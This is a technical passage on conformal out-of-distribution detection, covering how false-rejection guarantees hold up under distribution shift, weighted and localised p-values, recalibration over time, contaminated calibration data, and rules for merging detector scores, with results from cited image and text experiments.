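The guarantees so far rely on comparing a new case with calibration cases of the same kind. After deployment, the questions usually change, and the effect on the guarantees depends on which ones change. The system may receive more of the unfamiliar questions it is meant to refuse, or the questions it should accept may change because users phrase them differently or ask about new topics.

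An influx of unfamiliar questions does not change the false-rejection rate, which covers only acceptable questions. The ranking argument still holds if those questions follow the calibration distribution and the system scores each one with the same fixed function. But the guarantee sets no minimum detection rate for unfamiliar questions. Suppose a system abstains on 5% of familiar questions and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If 50 of 1,000 questions are unfamiliar, it answers 30 of them, about 3% of all its answers. If 500 are unfamiliar, it answers 300, or 39% of its answers. The 40% can also fall, because a new type of unfamiliar question may look ordinary on every score.

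A change in the acceptable questions breaks exchangeability. For example, if users start to dictate their questions, the transcripts may lack punctuation and have higher perplexity, although the answers are no harder to find. The system then declines too many of these questions because it ranks them against typed ones.

Researchers disagree about which changed inputs a system should accept. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes one view that models should handle every change in appearance and the detector should reject only new kinds of object. The paper supports the view that the detector should also reject an image so altered that the original task no longer makes sense. The developer of a given system settles the question by choosing the calibration set, so rejecting a shifted input is an error only if the developer wanted it accepted.

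### Two bounds for a fixed rule

Let $P$ be the old distribution of acceptable inputs, $Q$ the new one, and $A$ the set of inputs on which the system abstains. The calibration set and the threshold stay the same, so $A$ does too. The old false-rejection rate is $F_{\text{old}}=P(A)$ and the new one is $F_{\text{new}}=Q(A)$.

The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set:

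$$d=\sup_B |Q(B)-P(B)|.$$

Since $A$ is one of the sets $B$,

$$F_{\text{new}}\le F_{\text{old}}+d.$$

The other bound uses the density ratio. If no input is more than $M$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, then

$$F_{\text{new}}=\int_A q(x)\,dx\;\le\; M\int_A p(x)\,dx = M\,F_{\text{old}}.$$

Both bounds hold for every calibration set, so they apply to marginal and calibration-conditional guarantees. A larger calibration set makes $F_{\text{old}}$ more certain but does not change $d$ or $M$.

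The table shows the bounds for a rule with an old rate of 5%. In each row, one kind of acceptable question becomes more common, while the questions within each kind stay the same.

| Share of this kind, before and after | $d$ | $M$ | Limit from $d$ | Limit from $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 20 points | 3 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.1% to 3% | 2.9 points | 30 | 7.9% | None (above 100%) |
| 0% to 3% | 3 points | Infinite | 8% | None |

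The density ratio gives the tighter limit when a fairly common kind of question becomes more common. Total variation gives the tighter limit when a rare kind becomes more common but stays fairly rare. Actual rates are often lower than either limit. If the first row describes dictated questions, and the system declines 4% of typed questions and 14% of dictated ones, its overall rate of declining rises from 5% to 7%. It would reach 15% only if all the declined questions had been dictated.

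In practice $d$ is unknown, and a developer can more easily show that it is large than that it is small. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, no classifier can tell them apart with an accuracy above $(1+d)/2$, so 60% accuracy on held-out examples suggests that $d$ is at least 0.2. Accuracy no better than chance doesn't show that $d$ is small, because the classifier may just be poor.

For batches, *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) derives a similar bound on the false discovery rate, using the distance $d$ between score distributions instead of input distributions, but the worst case is much worse. If a procedure refuses either no inputs or at least $L$, each false refusal adds at most $1/L$ to the share of refusals that are false, so a shift adds at most $d/L$ for each ordinary input. In the earlier batch of 950 ordinary and 50 unfamiliar questions, $L$ was 10 with 999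 calibration questions, so a $d$ of 0.1 percentage points could add 9.5 points to the false discovery rate.

### Several scores under the same shift

A rule that merges $K$ scores uses only the vector $(S_1,\dots,S_K)$, so the developer can compute $d$ and $M$ for the joint distribution of the scores. These values are never larger than for the full inputs, because the scores discard information. For the same reason, they are never smaller than for any single score, so adding a score can raise the limits but never lower them.

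Suppose a system uses two independent, normally distributed scores, density and confidence, and new phrasing raises the density score of acceptable questions by one standard deviation without changing their confidence score.

| Rule | False-rejection rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Density alone | 5.0% | 26% |
| Both, merged with Bonferroni | 4.9% | 19% |

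Bonferroni abstains when either score is extreme, so the stable score can't make up for the unstable one. If $M_k$ is the largest density ratio for score $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight in the rule, the new rate is at most

$$\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k M_k.$$

If $M_k$ is 1 for confidence and 6 for density, equal weights give a limit of 17.5% at a 5% level. Giving density a tenth of the weight lowers the limit to 7.5%, but the rule then misses more questions that only the density score would catch.

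A shift can also change the dependence between scores without changing the distribution of any individual score. Suppose two scores are independent in the calibration set and the developer recalibrates the product of their p-values at 5%. If the scores become identical for new users, the rate rises to 9.3%. Bonferroni stays at or below 5% because its bound holds under any dependence. Recalibration gains power by using the dependence in the calibration data, so it loses its guarantee when that dependence changes.

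Benchmarks that count altered but familiar images as acceptable give some idea of which scores react to harmless changes. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes one such comparison, in which an ensemble of Mahalanobis distances had an average AUROC of 0.47 and fell below chance on four of five test sets. A relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a background distance as Ren and colleagues did for text, averaged 0.63. The comparison does not show how much of the ensemble's weakness comes from the altered images.

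### Measured false rejections after a shift

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that uses a recalibrated combination of two scores to find adversarial images, which attackers alter slightly to fool a classifier. The paper also tests the detector on images with harmless changes. One score measures how badly small networks reconstruct the classifier's earlier activations from its last layer. The other measures how much the output changes when the system transforms the image slightly. The detector ranks each score against clean images, converts the ranks to standard normal values and adds their squares. The sum is high if either score is unusually high or unusually low.

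Yun and colleagues used a ResNet-110 classifier on CIFAR-10. They trained the scores on 40,000 images, computed the ranks from another 5,000, set a 5% threshold on a third set of 5,000, and measured false rejections on a fourth. This is the valid procedure for recalibration, and the false rejection rate on unaltered images was close to 5%.

| Change to the images | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|
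| None | 5.58% |
| Contrast | 4.68% |
| Brightness | 5.22% |
| Blur | 6.46% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.00% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% |

Recalibrating the threshold on images with the same change restored all five rates to between 4.50% and 5.36%, without changing the scores. The contrast and brightness results were not enough to predict that pixelation would cause so many refusals. Some of these refusals may be useful if the classifier often mislabels pixelated images.

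A separate test used images with added random noise on which the classifier's prediction did not change. With the strongest noise, which could change each pixel by up to an eighth of its range, a threshold set for a 5% false-rejection rate rejected 17.5% of the images, and one set for 1% rejected 12.4%. Both rates rose by similar amounts, but the second was about 12 times its target, while the first was 3.5 times its target. A developer who chooses a very low false-rejection rate may therefore exceed it by a larger factor under the same shift.

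The same problem occurs with text. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) calibrated phishing detectors to flag 1% of legitimate messages in older public collections, then applied them to a 2025 collection. Classifiers based on word frequencies or embeddings flagged between 20.2% and 22.9% of its legitimate mail. A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. The classifiers still separated phishing from legitimate mail well when the researchers chose a threshold on the new mail, so the extra false alarms came from the old threshold rather than from a failure of the ranking.

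Hakim and colleagues also tried the strictest threshold that a conformal p-value allows, which is above the score of every legitimate calibration email. It still flagged 8.9% of the new legitimate mail. With that calibration set, the system could have met the 1% target only with an $\alpha$ so low that it never flagged anything.

Hakim and colleagues' own detector combines similarity to known phishing emails with fixed rules, for example about suspicious links. It flagged 5.4% of legitimate mail and caught 86.4% of the phishing. They attribute this stability to the similarity score, which uses no legitimate mail and is therefore less affected when that mail changes. Even so, the detector flagged legitimate mail at more than five times the target rate. Combining the score with rules probably contributed little to the stability, since the collections lacked the headers that many of the rules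 need.

Neither experiment used Bonferroni, Hommel's rule or any other rule that is valid under arbitrary dependence, so the predictions for those rules under shift come from the calculations above.

The same issue affects detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety training. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that developers often set thresholds on curated harmless prompts, which can differ greatly from what chatbot users write.

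### Weighted conformal p-values

If the developer knows how the acceptable questions have changed, the system can give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, assume a covariate shift: the distribution of some observed features $x$ changes, but everything else about an acceptable case keeps the same distribution given $x$. With $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ for the density ratio of these features, the weighted p-value is

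$$p^w=\frac{w(x_{\text{new}})+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1\{s_i\ge s_{\text{new}}\}}{w(x_{\text{new}})+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)}.$$

If all weights equal 1, the weighted p-value is the ordinary conformal p-value. Multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change the p-value. The proof adapts the ranking argument.

1. Put the calibration cases and the new case in one pool and forget which one is new.
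2. If case $j$ is the new one, its features come from $q$ and all the others come from $p$. The probability of this arrangement is proportional to $q(x_j)\prod_{i\ne j}p(x_i)$, which equals $w(x_j)\prod_i p(x_i)$.
3. The product is the same for every $j$, so case $j$ is the new one with probability proportional to $w(x_j)$.
4. The weighted p-value is the total probability of the cases in the pool that score at least as high as the new one. The chance that it is at most $t$ is therefore at most $t$.

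For example, the recalibrated p-value of the tenancy question was 0.04, because 39 of 999 calibration questions had a more extreme fused score. Suppose that 99 of the 999 were dictated, including 15 of the 39, and that the share of dictated questions has since risen from 10% to 30%. Each dictated question now has a weight of 3 and each typed one a weight of 0.78. If the tenancy question was typed, its p-value becomes 0.065, so at the 5% level the system answers it instead of declining.

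The weights depend on the features, not the scores, so the same weights work for distance, density, confidence and any fixed combination of them. The developer can merge several weighted p-values with Bonferroni or compute a single one for the combined score. In batches, weighting can break the positive dependence between p-values, so Jin and Candès replace the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a version that computes a separate set of auxiliary p-values for each input.

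Weights also help a developer who calibrates only on correctly answered questions. If the chance of a correct answer to a given question stays the same, the density ratio among correctly answered questions is $w(x)$ times a constant, and the constant cancels. The developer can then estimate the weights from new questions without checking their answers. Laghuvarapu and colleagues use this property to calibrate only on inactive molecules, without knowing which new molecules are active.

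### Estimating the weights

Developers rarely know $w$, but they can estimate it by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. If $c(x)$ is the classifier's probability that $x$ is new, then

$$\hat w(x)=\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}\cdot\frac{n_{\text{cal}}}{n_{\text{new}}}.$$

In *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) use a random forest for this and clip the weights at their 5th and 95th percentiles so that a few cases can't dominate.

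The classifier that sets the weights should be trained on acceptable new inputs, but real traffic also contains questions the system is meant to refuse. A classifier trained on all traffic may give these questions the largest weights, and a large weight raises the p-value. If 999 calibration weights add up to 999 and an unfamiliar question has a weight of 60, its p-value can't be lower than 60/1,059, or 5.7%, so a 5% test could never reject it, however extreme its score. For outlier detection, Jin and Candès describe avoiding this by letting only chosen features shift and testing whether the rest of the case is unusual given those features. For instance, a developer could weight questions by language or input method but not by the embedding that the distance score uses.

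Errors in the weights also weaken the guarantee, and Laghuvarapu and colleagues bound the effect. For a single case tested at 5%, their formula multiplies missing weight on calibration cases beyond the rejection threshold by 0.95 and excess weight on the other cases by only 0.05. Underweighting the high-scoring cases is therefore far more harmful than overweighting the low-scoring ones. If a developer ignored the rise in dictated questions and gave every question a weight of 1, the formula would limit the false-rejection rate to about 8.6% with a large calibration set. The true rate in that example was 7%.

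They also suggest three checks. The developer can test whether weighting brings a feature's average in the calibration set close to its average among the new inputs. The developer can also simulate a known shift within the labelled data and see whether the estimation method gives uniform p-values. The third check is a sensitivity analysis, in which the developer varies the weights within a plausible range and records the worst p-value. In their experiments with generated molecules, removing the weights pushed error rates above the target for some generators, especially when the target was strict.

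### Effective sample size and overlap

Weighting reduces the amount of information in the calibration set. Hennhöfer and Preisach measure this with a formula from survey sampling,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ if all weights are the same. When dictated questions rise from 10% to 30%, 999 calibration questions count as about 690. If they rise from 1% to 50%, each dictated calibration question has a weight of about 50, and the effective sample size drops to about 40.

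The smallest possible p-value is now $w(x_{\text{new}})$ divided by the sum of all the weights, including the new question's. For a dictated question in the extreme case, this minimum is about 4.8%. A 5% test can still reject the question, but only if the question outscores all ten or so dictated calibration questions and all but a few of the typed ones. Its p-value could not be small enough to meet the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold of 0.0034 from the earlier batch.

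Hennhöfer and Preisach measured how much detection power is lost through weighting on nine standard data sets, with a 10% false discovery rate target. On WDBC, a set of tumour measurements with 178 training cases, the unweighted procedure found 28% of the anomalies and the weighted one found none. Random smoothing raised these rates to 44% and 9%. The splits were random, so the ordinary cases had not shifted and the weights could only add noise. On a satellite data set with 2,199 training cases, weighting lowered the detection rate only from 26% to 25%.

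One remedy is to smooth the weighted distribution of calibration scores, which removes the lower limit on the p-values. With the weights included, this method found 35% of the anomalies on WDBC. However, the smoothed p-values are valid only in the limit of large samples, and they depend on accurate weights.

No method of weighting works for inputs that the calibration set doesn't cover. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* states that every feature value that occurs among the new inputs must also be possible among the calibration inputs. If users start asking questions in a language that the calibration set lacks, the true weight of those questions is infinite. Taken literally, the formula then gives a p-value of 1, and the system never abstains on them. If the developer clips the weights instead, the system compares the questions with others in different languages and may abstain on nearly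 all of them. In either case, the developer needs examples in the new language.

### Calibration by group and localised p-values

When the developer can see which group a question belongs to, a simpler way to protect against changes in the mix is to rank dictated questions only against dictated ones and typed questions only against typed ones. The false-rejection rate is then at most 5% in each group, so it is at most 5% for any mixture of them. This works without an estimate of the new mix, provided that the distribution of questions within each group stays the same and each group has enough calibration cases. A pooled calibration set, such as the mixture of CoQA and TriviaQA prompts that Li and colleagues used, does not give this protection.

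When the groups are image classes, the system doesn't know an image's true group when it decides whether to reject it. The test that rejects an image only if its p-value is low for every class keeps its guarantee when class proportions change, because the guarantee holds separately for each true class. If the system calibrates by predicted class instead, a change in class proportions can break the guarantee. Suppose that 5% of the images a network calls dogs are really cats, and that the system rejects 40% of these cats and about 3% of the real dogs, for an overall false-rejection rate of about 5%. If cats become five times as common relative to dogs, they make up 21% of the images called dogs, and the false-rejection rate rises to 11%.

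Localised p-values extend the idea to continuous features, such as the length of a question or the time of day. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, start from a weight $H(x_k,x_i)$ that is large when two cases have similar features. Within the pool of calibration cases and the new case, each case gets a local rank,

$$G_i=\frac{\sum_k H(x_k,x_i)\,\mathbf 1\{s_k\ge s_i\}}{\sum_k H(x_k,x_i)},$$

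the weighted share of its neighbours that score at least as high. The local rank of the new case is not a valid p-value by itself. The system therefore ranks it against the local ranks of the calibration cases:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: G_i\le G_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}.$$

This is recalibration in a single pool, so it is valid if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Wu and colleagues' full method also uses the rest of the test batch to estimate the local ranks, with weights that allow for outliers in the batch.

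The proof that localisation is valid doesn't cover covariate shift, because it assumes exchangeability, which requires the features to have the same distribution in the calibration and test sets. Localisation may still help in practice, because it spreads false rejections more evenly across the feature's range. Wu and colleagues tested this in simulations by shifting one feature of the test cases, with a target false discovery rate of 20%. The rate stayed below the target when they moved the feature's mean or increased its variance. It tended to exceed the target when they reduced the variance, but was still close to 20% at half the original variance.

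Wu and colleagues also tested their method on bicycle-rental counts, with the hour of the day as the local feature and artificially raised counts as outliers. Ordinary conformal p-values found 26% of the outliers with a false discovery rate of about 15%, and their method found 57% with a rate of about 16%. An earlier localised method found 39%, but its false discovery rate was 24%, above the 20% target. They suggest that dependence over time caused the excess.

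### Recalibration over time

When acceptable inputs drift, the direct remedy is to recalibrate on fresh data. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) notes that drift in legitimate behaviour shifts the actual false-alarm rate of every threshold, whichever calibration method produced it. A developer can calibrate on a moving window of recent acceptable questions, which assumes that drift within the window is small.

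*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* mentions a 2023 result that makes this precise by comparing the data with versions in which the new case has swapped places with a calibration case. If the cases are independent and calibration case $i$ comes from a distribution at distance $d_i$ from today's, the result implies that the false-rejection rate is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{2}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i.$$

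Suppose the distance grows by 0.1 percentage points a day and the team checks 100 questions daily. With a 30-day window, the limit at a 5% level is about 8%. A 10-day window lowers the limit to about 6%, but it also shrinks the calibration set from 3,000 questions to 1,000 and raises the standard deviation of the realised rate from 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

A team can also monitor the p-values to decide when to recalibrate. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* does this with a running product called a conformal martingale. In one version, the product starts at 1 and each new question multiplies it by $1/(2\sqrt{p_i})$, the same function that turned p-values into e-values. If nothing has changed and each p-value is valid given the earlier ones, the probability that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Six questions in a row with a p-value of 0.04 would raise it from 1 to 244.

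The simple product reacts slowly to a late change because ordinary questions usually shrink it. After 1,000 of them, triggering an alarm would typically take more than 200 consecutive p-values of 0.04. The software therefore offers a version that combines products started at different times. Using a single fixed calibration set causes another problem. All the p-values share that set's errors, so an unrepresentative set can eventually trigger an alarm without any shift.

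An alarm also doesn't show which questions have changed. In the paper's demonstration, the share of anomalies rises steadily from 0 to 100% after the first 1,000 observations. The alarm goes off even though the acceptable cases stay the same. If the system then recalibrated on all recent traffic, it would learn to accept the anomalies. Someone has to check that recent cases are acceptable before adding them to the calibration set.

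### Contaminated calibration data

Such checks are rarely perfect. Bates and colleagues assume clean calibration data, but the density-ratio bound shows what happens if a share $\pi$ of the calibration cases should have been refused. The calibration set then comes from a mixture in which acceptable cases have weight $1-\pi$, so no acceptable case is more than $1/(1-\pi)$ times as likely in new data as in the mixture. The false-rejection rate is therefore at most

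$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\pi}.$$

With 10% contamination, a 5% test rejects at most $0.05/(1 - 0.10) \approx 5.6\%$ of acceptable cases, whatever the contaminating cases look like. This assumes the cases are random draws from the mixture and the acceptable ones have not shifted. The same formula, with $\pi$ in place of 0.10, applies when a share $\pi$ of the supposedly correct answers in a calibration set is wrong.

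Contamination does more harm to detection. Suppose 10% of the calibration questions are unfamiliar and all of them score higher than every acceptable question, as they would with an excellent score. New unfamiliar questions of the same kind then get p-values spread evenly between 0 and 10%. A test at the 5% level rejects no acceptable questions but catches only half of the unfamiliar ones, whereas it would catch them all with a clean calibration set. Contamination reduces detection more when the score separates the two kinds of question better.

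## When does merging detect more than a single score or a simple average?

A valid rule can still miss most unfamiliar inputs. The number it detects depends on which scores those inputs affect and how strongly, which the developer rarely knows when choosing the rule. Two scores are enough to show the trade-offs.

### Two normal scores

Suppose two scores are independent and standard normal on ordinary questions, and an unfamiliar question shifts their means but not their spread. Magesh and colleagues use this setting to argue against simply adding scores. The table shows the detection power of several tests, each of which rejects 5% of ordinary questions, except Bonferroni, which rejects 4.9%.

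| Shift of the two means | First score alone | Sum | Bonferroni | Fisher | Best test for this shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 91% | 68% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| 0 and 3 | 5% | 68% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| 2 and 2 | 64% | 88% | 77% | 86% | 88% |
| 3 and −3 | 91% | 5% | 85% | 73% | 99.5% |

The sum does poorly when only one score shifts because it adds the noise of the other. The sum's standard deviation is $\sqrt2$, so a shift of 3 amounts to only 2.12 standard deviations. When the scores shift in opposite directions, the shifts cancel and the sum rejects unfamiliar questions no more often than ordinary ones.

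The rejection regions explain the other results. With the first score on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical, the sum rejects every point above the straight line where the two scores add up to 2.33. Bonferroni rejects every point where either score exceeds 1.96, an L-shaped region. Fisher's boundary is a curve that lies between these two where the scores are nearly equal. If the scores are equal, each must reach 1.16 for the sum, 1.32 for Fisher and 1.96 for Bonferroni. If the second score is 0, the first must reach 2.33 for the sum, 2.11 for Fisher and 1.96 for Bonferroni. Under Fisher's rule, a first score of 2.38 is enough however low the second is, whereas under the sum the first score must rise by as much as the second falls.

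The sum can detect more than Bonferroni even when the second score moves less than the first. If the first moves by 3, the second needs to move by only about 0.95.

Magesh and colleagues use the Simes rule in their version of the example and give a lower limit on its power. The rule detects at least as much as the better of the two scores would alone at a 2.5% level. With shifts of 1 and −1, this limit is 17%, compared with 5% for the sum. They acknowledge that the sum is better when both means rise by 1, where it detects 41% and Simes 32%. The lower limit is useful only if at least one score rises. If both means fall by 1, the limit is 0.15%. Real scores can fall, as perplexity did on the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

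No test can match the last column in every row. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test against known shifts $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ rejects when $\mu_1T_1+\mu_2T_2$ is large, where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the scores. The slope of the rejection boundary depends on the ratio of the shifts, so no single rule is most powerful for every ratio. Haroush and colleagues cite a 1954 paper by Birnbaum for the general result, and add that every reasonable detector is the most powerful in some setting.

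If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 among ordinary questions and the developer recalibrates the sum, its power against shifts of 2 and 2 falls from 88% to 75%, because the second score partly repeats the first. Correlation can help if only the first score shifts. The best test then subtracts half the second score from the first, which removes some of the noise they share, and detects 97% instead of 91%. The relative Mahalanobis distance of Ren and colleagues works similarly.

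### The cost of uninformative scores

Each score that does not react to the unfamiliar input weakens a merged test, and Haroush and colleagues explain how this happens for two rules. In Fisher's rule, every uninformative p-value adds noise to the total. The Simes rule multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of p-values, so having more of them requires a more extreme value. Suppose one score has a mean shift of 3, and all the others are independent and do not shift.

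| Number of scores | Bonferroni | Fisher | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 85% | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 76% | 66% | 38% |
| 11 | 67% | 47% | 23% |

Bonferroni loses the least because the useless scores affect it only through the threshold. Hommel's rule, which corrects for arbitrary dependence, would detect 52% with eleven scores.

A second score is still worth adding if it catches inputs that the first one misses. In this example, Bonferroni detects six percentage points fewer inputs than the first score alone when only the first score reacts, but about 80 points more when only the second does. It therefore detects more overall if at least 7% of unfamiliar inputs affect only the second score. Adding a score is a sensible precaution when the developer does not know what unfamiliar inputs will look like, but a tenth or eleventh is harder to justify, especially if it resembles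 the ones already included.

### Eleven scores in an image classifier

The main experiments on images date from 2020 to 2023 and use networks that are small by current standards. Magesh and colleagues tested their Algorithm 1 on two pre-trained classifiers, ResNet34 and DenseNet. CIFAR-10 was the familiar data, and the unfamiliar images came from SVHN, ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN. ResNet34 had eleven scores: five Mahalanobis distances, five scores based on correlations between features (called Gram scores) and the energy score. DenseNet had nine scores, with a Mahalanobis distance and a Gram score from each of four layers, plus the energy score.

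The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that ResNet34's detectors caught while rejecting 10% of CIFAR-10 images.

| Detector | SVHN | ImageNet | LSUN | iSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73.2 | 76.8 | 81.2 | 80.1 |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | 82.8 | 85.5 | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| Gram scores, summed over layers | 96.0 | 92.3 | 95.9 | 95.1 |
| Majority vote of all eleven | 81.1 | 86.5 | 91.3 | 89.2 |
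| Bonferroni, all eleven | 96.4 | 95.9 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| Algorithm 1, five Mahalanobis distances | 87.9 | 96.9 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| Algorithm 1, all eleven | 97.1 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 |

The merged rule's detection rate stays between 97.0% and 98.0% across the four sets. Single detectors vary more, particularly on DenseNet, where the energy score detected 96.9% of LSUN images but only 42.4% of SVHN images. Magesh and colleagues recorded which scores triggered the rejections. On ResNet34, the Mahalanobis distances from layers 2, 3 and 5 triggered rejections on the three photograph collections but rarely on SVHN, while the scores from layer 4 triggered more on SVHN. A developer who chose a single layer by testing on LSUN would therefore have picked one that rarely flags the house numbers in SVHN.

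From the reported setup, the guarantee of Theorem 1 does not appear to cover these detection rates. The tables compare every method at a false-alarm rate of 10%, which implies thresholds that actually produce that rate. Magesh and colleagues mention the guaranteed thresholds only where they measure false-alarm rates separately. With those thresholds, the merged rule would have rejected fewer ordinary images and caught fewer unfamiliar ones.

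Matching the false-alarm rates also removes the correction for arbitrary dependence. Algorithm 1 is the Simes rule with every threshold divided by the same constant, and scaling the thresholds until the rule rejects 10% of ordinary images cancels that constant. The results therefore show how well the Simes rule orders images, but not how much that correction would reduce detection.

Magesh and colleagues used 5,000 images from the training data for calibration and the other 45,000 to fit the scores. If the networks' pre-training included those 5,000, the calibration images were not exchangeable with new ones. This would weaken the false-rejection guarantee but affect a comparison at matched rates much less.

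#### Subsets that did better

Magesh and colleagues report that their method gave the best result in all 16 combinations of familiar data, unfamiliar data and network, but this claim counts results from every subset of scores they merged. Merging all the scores was best in only three of the eight CIFAR-10 cases. On DenseNet, for example, leaving out the Gram scores raised detection of ImageNet photographs from 97.2% to 98.1%.

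With SVHN as the familiar data, merging only the Mahalanobis distances was best or tied for best in all eight cases. The largest difference was on DenseNet with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, where merging the four distances detected 97.6% of the unfamiliar inputs and merging all nine scores detected 95.2%. The Gram scores detected only 72.8%, so including them mostly added noise.

A developer might merge all nine scores because the best subset is not known in advance. On ResNet34 with CIFAR-10, merging only the Mahalanobis distances was slightly better than the full merge on LSUN but nine points worse on SVHN. The advantage of the full merge is smaller on DenseNet, where merging the Mahalanobis distances and energy detected between 94.0% and 98.2% of out-of-distribution inputs, and merging all nine scores detected between 94.6% and 97.8%.

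Results were less favourable to merging when the familiar data was CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Magesh and colleagues left out the energy score because they expected it to be unreliable with so many classes. On DenseNet with SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the summed Gram scores caught 77.9%, while merging the Gram scores with the Mahalanobis distances caught 70.8%. Merging lowered detection because the Mahalanobis distances were a weaker signal, catching only 62.8% on their own.

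### Merging compared with votes and sums

Magesh and colleagues also compare Algorithm 1 with what they call naive averaging, and conclude from its poor results that ad hoc combinations do not work well. Their baseline is actually a majority vote. Each score $T_i$ has a threshold $\tau_i$, and the rule rejects an image if

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\{T_i\ge\tau_i\}\ge\frac12.$$

A majority vote over eleven scores rejects an image only if at least six scores exceed their thresholds. The vote ignores how far a score exceeds its threshold, so one extreme score counts as only one vote. If the scores are independent and the vote rejects 5% of ordinary images, each score must exceed its threshold on about 27% of them. Suppose an unfamiliar image pushes one score to an arbitrarily extreme value and leaves the rest unchanged. Bonferroni would always reject this image, but the vote's chance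 of rejecting it would be only about 10.5%, up from 5% for an ordinary image.

The experiment shows that a majority vote is a poor rule for these scores, but it does not test the two heuristics a developer would be most likely to use, an average of ranks and a recalibrated sum. Both keep the information that the vote discards.

The Gram results come closer to such a test. The Gram baseline divides each layer's score by its average and adds the results, while Magesh and colleagues merge the same layer scores with Algorithm 1. Across the 16 cases with CIFAR-10 or SVHN as the familiar data, merging detected on average only 0.4 percentage points more than the sum, and half of that difference came from a single case. With CIFAR-100 and ResNet34, the sum was much better.

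| Unfamiliar images | Gram scores, summed | Gram scores, Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 71.6% | 58.5% |
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 74.4% |
| LSUN | 78.4% | 66.6% |
| iSUN | 83.2% | 53.7% |

On DenseNet, the two methods differed by less than two points in every case. So most of the improvement Magesh and colleagues found probably came from using more kinds of score rather than from replacing a sum with a multiple-testing rule. The Mahalanobis comparison is similarly complicated because the baseline uses one layer and the merged version uses four or five.

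Haroush and colleagues compared their Max-Simes-Fisher detector with several earlier detectors at a 5% false-alarm rate. Max-Simes-Fisher merges p-values from every channel and layer. The benchmark has 18 cases because it tests two networks on three sets of familiar images, each paired with three sets of unfamiliar images.

| Detector | Average detection | Standard deviation across cases | Worst case |
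|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 46.7% | Not listed here | 15.0% |
| Mahalanobis, weighted sum over layers | 86.1% | 17.4 | 41.9% |
| ResFlow, weighted sum over layers | 89.6% | 13.8 | 48.9% |
| Gram scores, summed over layers | 94.9% | 6.4 | 80.4% |
| Max-Simes-Fisher | 96.4% | 4.7 | 83.7% |

Max-Simes-Fisher detected more than the summed Gram scores in 12 cases, less in five and the same in one. Its statistics also took about one thirty-fifth of the time to compute. But the two detectors use different signals, so the 1.5-point difference in detection can't be attributed to the merging rule alone.

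Another experiment by Haroush and colleagues compares detectors that use more similar signals. They computed Mahalanobis distances at each layer, as the original detector did, but merged the p-values with Fisher's rule instead of using a weighted sum. Average detection rose from 83.9% to 86.7%, and the developer no longer needed adversarial examples to choose the weights. Individual results varied widely. On ResNet34 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, detection of LSUN images rose from 38% to 90%, but detection of SVHN images fell from 67% to 23%. The original detector also altered each image slightly before scoring it, so the merging rule was not the only difference.

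Raghuram and colleagues also merge evidence across layers, but their layer scores depend on the classes of an image's nearest neighbours. Their detector, JTLA, can compute a p-value for each pair of layers as well as for each layer, to capture joint effects. Ten layers plus the input give 11 single p-values and 55 pair p-values, and they advise against using all pairs in networks with more than a few tens of layers. They compared JTLA with five other detectors on three image data sets and report that it was effective against both unfamiliar images and attacks, including one designed to defeat it. Haroush and colleagues suggest that JTLA's reliance on nearest neighbours explains why it did worse than the Mahalanobis detector on simple benchmarks.

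### Fisher's rule with generative models

Bergamin and colleagues used Fisher's rule to merge two statistics from a generative model of images: how typical an image's likelihood is, and how sensitive that likelihood is to changes in the model's parameters. They compared Fisher's rule with DoSE, an earlier heuristic that estimates how each statistic is distributed among ordinary images and adds up the log-densities.

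The table shows the AUROC averaged over five training runs of a hierarchical variational autoencoder. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothes, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CelebA contains pictures of faces.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Typicality | Sensitivity | Fisher | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST and MNIST | 0.506 | 0.953 | 0.922 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.871 | 0.781 | 0.884 | 0.852 |
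| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.820 | 0.757 | 0.851 | 0.825 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.550 | 0.586 | 0.592 | 0.599 |

Fisher's rule beat each statistic alone when both carried some information. In the first row, typicality was no better than chance, so including it diluted the combined score, as in the normal example, and reduced the AUROC by 0.03.

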